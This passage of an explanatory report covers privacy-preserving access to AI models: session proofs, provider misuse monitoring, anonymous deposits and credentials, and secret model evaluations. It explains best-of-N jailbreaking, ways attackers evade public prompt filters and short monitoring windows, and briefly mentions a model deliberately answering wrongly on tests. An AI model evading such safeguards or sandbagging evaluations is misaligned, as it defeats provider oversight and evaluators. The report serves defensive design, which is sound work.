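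### Proofs from an encrypted web session

A saved chat doesn't prove to anyone else what a server returned. The browser and the server share the same encryption keys, so the user could have written the server's side of the conversation. TLSNotary, which the ProxyGPT prototype uses to audit its volunteers, prevents this by splitting the keys:

1. The user's software and a notary connect to the provider together. Each holds only part of the keys, and they use multi-party computation to encrypt the request.
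2. The provider sees an ordinary connection and answers as usual.
3. The user's software commits to the exchange, and the notary signs the commitment without seeing the text.
4. The user shows a third party some parts of the exchange and keeps others hidden, such as the prompt or the account key. The third party checks them against the notary's signature.

The third party has to trust that the user and the notary didn't work together, because with both parts of the keys they could forge the exchange.

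Hiding the prompt weakens the evidence. If the evaluator shows a journalist an alarming answer without the prompt, the journalist can't rule out that the prompt told the model to write exactly those words. The evaluator could commit to its prompts beforehand and add a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden prompt is one of them.

Session proofs are useful against relays that swap models. A relay could prove to the user that the official provider received the prompt and returned the answer, without revealing the relay's account key. Unlike Guan's scheme, this wouldn't require the provider to sign receipts. The proof may also include the model's name from the provider's reply, but it would still be valid if the provider ran a cheaper model under that name. ProxyGPT's audits were also too slow for more than occasional checks.

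## Policing misuse without reading prompts

A provider that can't identify its users or can't read their prompts has fewer ways to stop people from using its model for crimes. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that checking requests one at a time was no longer enough for their strongest models. Many of their business customers would not accept having prompts stored for software to compare later, so both companies designed systems that search for patterns without showing prompts to their own staff. Cryptography offers other options, such as a deposit that users lose if they break the rules.

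### What a single request can't show

Providers run automated classifiers on each request. The classifiers still work if the user connects through a proxy and pays anonymously, because the provider can read the prompt and refuse to answer. They can also check a whole conversation, since each request includes the earlier messages.

These checks miss misuse spread over separate conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In it, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a security professional, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

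Attackers can also keep trying until something works. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. A provider that can link the attempts to an account can block that account after the first few dozen, but it can't do this if each attempt comes with a fresh anonymous token. The provider could still notice hundreds of nearly identical prompts if it stored them, so the attacker benefits most when the provider can neither link requests nor store them.

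Monitoring can protect customers too. If a thief steals a company's login details, the provider may notice unusual activity on the account. If the company uses unlinkable tokens instead, the provider has no record of its usual activity to compare with.

Anonymous access also makes it easier to resell a model to people the provider has banned, and to copy it by training another model on its answers. A rival that wants ten million answers could spread its questions over 20,000 accounts, so that each account sends only 500. The provider then has to look for what the accounts have in common, such as a bank card, a network address or similar prompts. Anonymous payment hides the card, and proxies hide the address. The rival still has to pay for every answer, but that may be cheaper than developing a model of the same quality.

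### The case against keeping logs

Most people whose prompts a provider stores have done nothing wrong, and the same is probably true even of those its software flags. Suppose 100 of a million users are planning an attack, and the software flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. If staff then read the flagged conversations, about 92% of the people affected are innocent.

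Stored prompts can also reach people they weren't kept for. Courts made OpenAI preserve and hand over chats, and an intruder downloaded stored prompts from Together AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* draws a comparison with Flock Safety, a surveillance company that, after dozens of cases of abuse by police, cut its retention period to seven days.

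Some organisations can't let a provider's staff read their prompts, even to dismiss a false alarm. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or information that could move share prices. They may also have to notify all their own clients and change contracts if another company stores their data. The firm with the draft merger agreement would have this problem. According to The Next Web, storage by the provider is also hard to approve under data protection law in Europe.

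These objections apply mainly to logs that the provider can read, and less to records that only the customer can open, which both companies eventually adopted.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and now also covers their successors. For other models, customers keep their existing terms. The rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already stored consumers' chats. By default, none of its staff can read the retained prompts. A small group of approved reviewers can open anything the automated system flags, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the prompts after 30 days unless they were flagged or the law requires it to keep them. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular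 and that it could lose business, especially if competitors didn't do the same.

OpenAI took a different approach with Private Safety Processing, previewed on 19 August, in which automated systems examine related requests together. The prompts stay on the customer's infrastructure, though OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. When the system detects possible misuse, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI decides whether to act, but can't read the prompts unless the customer shares them. The exception for suspected child abuse images still applies. By late November, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI was offering businesses a package of this system and Private Inference, its sealed servers.

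On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen login details. They send any warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Customers can choose to store the data in their own cloud account, use their own encryption keys, and have fully automated review. These are separate options, so storing the data themselves may not be enough to keep Anthropic's reviewers out. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage and data transfer.

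Anthropic runs its classifiers on requests as they arrive, even from customers who have ZDR only until the system is ready, and it can withdraw their ZDR if it finds misuse.

| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of stored prompts | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google for customers who buy through their clouds | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's | Customer's cloud account, if it chooses this |
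| Who controls the keys | The company that stores the data, or eligible customers if they choose | Customer | Customer, if it chooses this |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations | Category and severity of alerts | No conversations, with fully automated review |
| Who investigates | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Customer | Customer, with fully automated review |

According to the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, cited in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Anthropic in August wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards brought Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position.

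Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are for organisations, so neither helps a patient like Nora who uses an ordinary consumer account. They would help the firm, but its cloud account could then contain a record of its prompts, and an opponent in a lawsuit might demand that record from the firm itself.

### What customers should ask

OpenAI promised a white paper with technical details, and Miller links to one that it has since published. A customer considering either system should look for answers to several questions that the two announcements leave open:

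- Where does the monitoring software run? It has to decrypt prompts to examine them. If it runs on an ordinary server, someone who controls that server could make it save them. In a trusted execution environment, attestation would let the customer check the software first.
- Who defines the categories? "Cyberattack, high severity" reveals little about a prompt. But if the provider or a government could add a category for one company's name, the alerts would reveal who had asked about that company.
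- Can the system detect an attack spread across several customers? An attacker might steal login details from five companies and use each for one step of an attack. No single company's records would show the whole attack.
- What if the customer is the attacker? Warnings sent only to the customer would be useless, and the customer might delete the stored prompts. OpenAI would at least get the category and severity. Anthropic doesn't say whether it also receives a signal.
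- How often is the system wrong? Neither announcement gives the share of misuse that it catches or the share of alerts that are false.

False alerts are especially difficult to resolve. If OpenAI knows only that an alert was about a cyberattack, it can't tell whether the alert was a mistake. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption and sealed hardware can improve both safety and privacy, but lists appeals among the remaining challenges. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* describes a general appeals process in which users write to the company, which may reconsider if they provide more information. Under Private Safety Processing, that information would probably include the prompts the customer wanted to keep private.

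### A deposit the provider can burn

A provider can't punish anonymous users by closing their accounts, but it could penalize them financially. In Crapis and Buterin's proposal for anonymous usage credits, users pay a second deposit, *S*, in addition to the one that pays for their queries. If a prompt breaks the provider's rules, for example by asking for help with building a weapon, the provider can have the smart contract burn *S* by sending it to an address from which nobody can recover it. The provider can't keep the money, so it has no direct financial reason to accuse innocent users.

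The blockchain records each burn with the offending call's nullifier, and the provider can add a reason or a hash of the evidence. Anyone can count how many deposits a provider burns, but they can't tell how many of those burns were justified unless the provider publishes the prompts, which would permanently expose the users' text.

The proposal also has a gap, because the contract can't tell whose *S* to burn. The provider gives it a nullifier, which is designed to hide the deposit it belongs to. One solution would be to hold every *S* until its owner wants it back, and then require a zero-knowledge proof that none of the owner's nullifiers is on the list of burns. The proof would have to cover every ticket the owner could have used, which was nearly 500 in the earlier example.

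A deposit deters people only if they expect to lose more than they gain. Suppose the deposit *S* is $50 and the provider catches 20% of violations. Someone planning a single violation expects to lose $10, which wouldn't stop an extortionist hoping for $10,000. A much larger deposit would shut out most ordinary users and make mistakes more costly for honest users. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 10,000, someone who sends 5,000 harmless prompts has a 39% chance of losing the deposit.

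The provider alone decides whether a prompt broke the rules, and the proposal includes no appeals process. Nobody can reverse a burn, so a fairer version would lock the money for a few weeks before burning it. During that time, the user could prove anonymously that the nullifier was theirs and ask an independent reviewer to look at the prompt.

### Credentials for vetted users

Some critics of anonymous payment want providers to check everyone's identity. Anonymous credentials can keep that check separate from the queries. An issuer checks the user's passport or professional licence once and signs a credential. The user can later prove they hold a credential without revealing which one. For example, Anthropic gives only approved partners access to Claude Mythos 5.2. A partner could use a credential to prove it was approved without naming itself, although the anonymity set would be no larger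 than the number of partners.

The credential proves only that the holder passed the check, not that they have good intentions or haven't lent the credential to someone else. The issuer decides who qualifies, so it should also have to hear appeals from applicants it rejects. These appeals don't threaten prompt privacy, because the applicants haven't sent any prompts yet.

A provider can also ban someone without knowing who they are. Patrick Tsang and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2007, called blacklistable anonymous credentials. The following is a simplified version with small numbers, where every result is the remainder after division by 23:

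1. The user's credential contains a secret key, here 5. For each session, the user's software picks a random number, here 2, and raises it to the power of the key. 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, which leaves 9. It sends the pair (2, 9) and proves that it used the key in the credential.
2. If the user breaks the rules in that session, the provider adds (2, 9) to a public ban list.
3. In the next session, the software picks 3 and sends (3, 13). With numbers of realistic size, the provider can't tell that both pairs come from the same key.
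4. Before the provider answers, the software must prove that its key does not turn 2 into 9. A user whose key is 6 can do this, because 2<sup>6</sup> leaves 18. The banned user can't.

The ban doesn't reveal the user's name or link their earlier sessions, whereas the double-spending trap does both. The provider can also reverse the ban by taking the pair off the list. The banned user can see which session caused the ban, and can appeal by proving that the pair is theirs and showing only that conversation.

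In this design, the proving work grows with the length of the ban list. If each entry took a millisecond to prove, 10,000 bans would add ten seconds to every session. Bans also work only if people can't easily get another credential, so the issuer must limit each person to one. The provider must still detect a violation before it can ban anyone, and the credential doesn't help with detection.

### Proving that a hidden prompt passes a filter

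A user can prove that a prompt passes a filter without showing the prompt to the provider. The idea comes from zero-knowledge middleboxes, which Paul Grubbs and colleagues proposed in 2022 for networks that block certain websites. Suppose a school blocks gambling sites, but its pupils' computers encrypt their requests for website addresses. Each computer could attach a proof that the encrypted request isn't for a blocked site. In the researchers' faster tests, a proof took several seconds to make and a few milliseconds to check.

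For an AI prompt, the user's software would prove two things:

1. It knows the text inside this particular encrypted message.
2. The public filter accepts that text.

Without the first statement, a user could make the proof about a harmless prompt and send a different one.

Such a proof isn't necessary if the model runs in a trusted execution environment, because the filter can run there too and the provider can use attestation to check that it does. With fully homomorphic encryption, the provider could run a classifier on the encrypted prompt, but only the user could decrypt the result. A filter proof is more useful with encrypted prompts because the provider can check it without decrypting anything.

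Proving that a prompt contains no words from a forbidden list is relatively quick, but users can easily evade the list by misspelling the words. A language model would make a better filter, but proving its output takes much longer. Even with GPT-2 Small, which would probably make a poor filter, Nora's laptop would need more than two minutes to produce the proof for a short prompt.

A public filter also helps attackers, who can try thousands of variations of a prompt on their own computers and send only one that passes, so the provider never sees the failed attempts. Keeping the filter secret would prevent this, but then users couldn't run it to make the proof.

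Mistakes do less harm with a filter than with a deposit. If the filter rejects a harmless prompt, the user finds out before sending it, loses nothing and can rephrase it. Whoever maintains the filter decides what it blocks, but anyone can test it and publish examples of its errors.

### Keeping a record across sessions

Anonymous deposits, bans and filter proofs can all enforce a rule about a single prompt. Houze's example is harder to police because neither conversation breaks a rule. As Gogia told CBINEWS, a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

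The user's own software could store a risk score between calls. In the second version of the usage credits, the server adds refunds to a hidden total without knowing whose it is. It could add risk points to a hidden score in the same way, and users would have to prove that their score was below a limit before making another call. Unlike with refunds, users would benefit from presenting an older, lower score, so each signed score would also need a nullifier to prevent reuse.

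This would work against best-of-N jailbreaking if the classifier gave a few points to each failed attempt, but it wouldn't catch Houze's attacker, whose questions might both score zero. The server could instead keep a hidden mark for each subject and stop anyone who had asked about both software weaknesses and remote access, though that would block many security professionals. Ten attackers who divided up the work would also each have a low score.

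A program has to read two conversations to judge them together. It could run in a trusted execution environment, store each user's recent prompts under a pseudonym, and send the provider only the category and severity of an alert. The provider's staff would not see the user's name or the text. This supports OpenAI's claim that safety checks don't require its staff to read prompts, even when the checks cover many sessions.

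But the program itself could then link a user's conversations to each other. An attacker who broke into it could read weeks of those conversations instead of only the current one, and might identify the user from them. Keeping a shorter history would reduce the damage but miss slower attacks. With a seven-day window, someone could ask about the software's weakness on the first day of the month and about remote access on the ninth, and the program would never check the two questions together.

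## Testing a closed model with secret questions

An evaluator's test questions lose much of their value once the provider can train on them or recognise them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the researchers accessed the models in ways that didn't rule out training on their prompts. The survey counted about 4.7 million leaked test items from 263 benchmarks.

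Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. A detailed question about making a biological weapon can teach a reader something even without the answer, so a government institute may be unable to share it with any company.

### Who the evaluator has to trust

With an open model, the evaluator can download the weights and run the test privately. For closed models, Rajore and colleagues' platform, TRUCE, offers four arrangements. They measured three of these arrangements using Llama-2-7B, an open model, and 5,153 test items.

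| Arrangement | Who must be trusted | Time per item | Data sent for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's API | The provider, not to keep or train on the questions | No measurement | No measurement |
| Third party runs the test | The third party, with both the questions and the weights | 0.0530 seconds | 26 GB |
| Sealed hardware | The chip maker, and the software inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) | 0.0535 seconds | 26 GB |
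| Multi-party computation (MPC) | Both sides, to follow the protocol | 12.3 seconds | 198,997 GB |

The TEE added about 1% to the running time. MPC between the evaluator and the provider would take almost 18 hours for the whole test instead of under five minutes. It also requires the provider to reveal the model's architecture.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, estimate that moving 5 petabytes out of a cloud costs $450,000. At that rate, the MPC test would cost about $18,000 in data transfer if the two sides used different clouds. They also explain that third parties are rarely practical because few organisations have the expertise and security to handle a company's trade secrets, and both sides have to trust the same one.

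### A trial run with GPT-2

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried the sealed-hardware arrangement with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Anthropic supplied the model, and the institute supplied the evaluation code and a set of biology questions. Neither the model nor the questions were really secret. The model was GPT-2, standing in for Anthropic's own models, and the questions came from a public dataset, CAMEL Biology. The test used only five rows of it, according to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, who describe the procedure:

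1. Each organisation put its model or data on its own server, with an invented mock version in the same format.
2. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code, and submitted it with rules for what could go in and come out.
3. Both organisations reviewed and signed all the code, without seeing each other's data.
4. The model and the questions travelled over encrypted connections to a TEE with an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.
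5. The approved code ran, the researcher received the results, and the machine shut down.

The TEE certified that it had run only the code both sides approved. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, including the part that fed questions to the model, but not the questions themselves. The researcher couldn't see the weights but could see the model's architecture, which a company might want to hide in a real test.

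Beers and Toner say the run took under two hours. Trask and colleagues report that agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Transferring the data, running the code and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The trial therefore mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on what to run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) still considered the method too inefficient for leading models.

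### Real secrets on both sides

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the missing step was a test in which two organisations protected assets that were actually confidential. Google DeepMind announced such a test on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model that fits on one H100 GPU.

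Two evaluators tested it. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore. Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

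A company may also want to hide some of the code that runs its model, but hidden code could copy the questions out of the TEE. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each side black out parts of its code. Software then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. Hidden code could multiply two matrices, for example, but couldn't open a network connection.

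The engineers couldn't fully apply this to Gemini, because replacing all of Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and agreed to go ahead with some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders can't reproduce the operating system builds, because this requires private signing keys. The test therefore protects the questions better against an accidental leak into training data than against a deliberate attempt by Google to obtain them.

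Larger models need many GPUs, and Trask and colleagues say their next step is to use clusters of sealed machines. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing time. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

### Checking a test that nobody can read

If the questions stay secret, the provider and the public can't tell whether they are any good. Rajore and colleagues suggest the following check:

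1. The evaluator publishes a separate commitment to each question and its answer.
2. An auditor picks 100 of them at random.
3. The evaluator opens those 100 commitments, and the auditor reads the questions.

If at least 5% of the questions were bad, the chance that all 100 in the sample were good would be at most 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. The evaluator has to show those 100 questions to the auditor.

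A dishonest evaluator could pass the check with good questions and then use bad ones in the real test. To prevent this, the TEE can compare the questions it receives with the published commitments before it runs the model.

### Proving a score on public questions

A provider can also prove a test score without sealed hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that need no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The provider commits to its weights, runs the model on a public test and makes a proof for each answer. Anyone can then check that the same committed model gave all the answers, and calculate the score. A further proof can hide the individual answers and reveal only the score.

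A customer can later challenge the provider to prove that a particular answer came from the model with that score. The provider can send the answer immediately and make the proof afterwards, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove".

The proof shows that a committed model reached a certain score. It could hide the questions from the public by referring to a hash of the test, but the provider still reads them. South and colleagues add that a score on a test nobody knows anything about is uninformative by itself, though it could be used to compare two models.

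In 2024 the method worked only for very small models. Proving one token from a language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes, so 1,000 one-token answers would have taken about 32 days on one machine. The later zkLLM system takes minutes per proof with Llama-2-7B, which has more than 25,000 times as many parameters. At one proof per answer, 1,000 answers would still take several days.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extend such proofs to training. The provider commits to its training data as well as its weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. It can then prove the result of any check an outsider requests, so an evaluator could find out whether the training data contained old test questions. The researchers demonstrated this only on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than leading language models.

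Sealed hardware can provide a similar certificate and keep the questions secret too. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a TEE runs the test and publishes a signed record that links hashes of the model and the test to the score. When someone later queries the model in another TEE, the answer comes with a statement that the model is the one in the record.

Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary Amazon processors. It generated 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while the uncompressed model on an unsealed GPU generated 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. Most of the difference comes from running without a GPU. Rajore and colleagues' 1% figure suggests that a sealed GPU would remove nearly all of the difference.

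### Publishing questions with hashed answers

For some tests, only the answers are dangerous. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes publishing the questions openly with a hash of each correct answer:

1. Experts write questions and hash the answers, combining each answer with its question.
2. They answer each other's questions and hash those answers in the same way.
3. An auditor keeps the questions on which enough experts' hashes agree, without ever seeing the answers.
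4. Anyone can put the questions to a model, hash its answers and count the matches.

Even a small difference in spelling changes the hash completely, so the method can't grade explanations. Each question needs one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical.

An attacker can easily guess short answers, such as yes or no, by hashing each possibility. An ordinary commitment prevents this with a secret random string, but a hashed test can't use one because everyone must be able to check an answer. Including the question in the hash only stops an attacker from preparing one table of hashes for all the questions.

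Bricman's other defence is a deliberately slow hash function, which takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. Trying 10,000 chemical names would take a week on one core, but only ten minutes on 1,000 cores. A language model can also suggest the most likely names first. If the right name is among its first 100 suggestions, a single core finds it in under two hours.

Hashing the answers keeps dangerous knowledge from spreading, but the questions are still public, so a provider could pay experts to answer them and train its model on the results. Hashing also doesn't reveal when a model deliberately gives a wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly.

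### With only API access and a proxy

Most evaluators can't get a provider to put its model in a jointly controlled TEE. With ordinary API access, the provider receives every question, but the following procedure limits the damage:

1. Set aside any question that is too dangerous to share. A proxy doesn't hide its content, and the provider's misuse classifiers may flag it for staff to read.
2. Publish a commitment to the whole test, to show later that the questions didn't change.
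3. Split the remaining questions at random into two halves. Send one half and keep the other in reserve.
4. Choose a proxy whose own account has zero data retention and excludes training on prompts. An evaluator who applies for zero data retention directly has to identify itself to the provider.
5. Test the proxy by sending it public questions and sending the same ones to the official API. If the answers differ significantly, the proxy may have swapped the model, or the provider may treat the evaluator's own account differently. A colleague's ordinary account can help to tell which.
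6. Buy anonymous tokens well in advance. Send each question in a new conversation, over several days, worded like an ordinary user's request.
7. Grade the answers by hand or with a local model. Using another company's closed model for grading would give that company the questions too, and perhaps the correct answers.
8. Record the date and the model's version. Treat every question sent as exposed, and use fresh ones from the reserve for the next model.

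Several signs suggest that questions have leaked:

- A newer model improves much more on the questions already sent than on the reserve. Suppose an older model would have scored about 50% on both halves, with 200 questions in each, and the new one scores 70% on the exposed half and 55% on the reserve. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 5 points, so a 15-point gap is strong evidence of a leak.
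- The model can complete an exposed question from its first few words.
- The model picks out the original wording of a question from several rewordings more often than chance. Rajore and colleagues warn that this test is unreliable if the rewordings change the meaning, which happens more often in languages other than English.
- The score drops when the evaluator changes names and numbers in the exposed questions without making them harder.
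- A planted detail turns up elsewhere. The evaluator could put an invented chemist's name in one question and later ask a new model who that person is, or include a unique web link and see whether anyone opens it.

The second and third checks resend the questions, so the evaluator should use them only on questions it has already retired. A model can recognise and remark that it seems to be taking a test without having seen the questions before.

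A leak may produce none of these signs. If the provider used the exposed questions to write similar ones for training, the model could improve equally on both halves. The evaluator would then see no gap and might mistake the higher scores for a general improvement.
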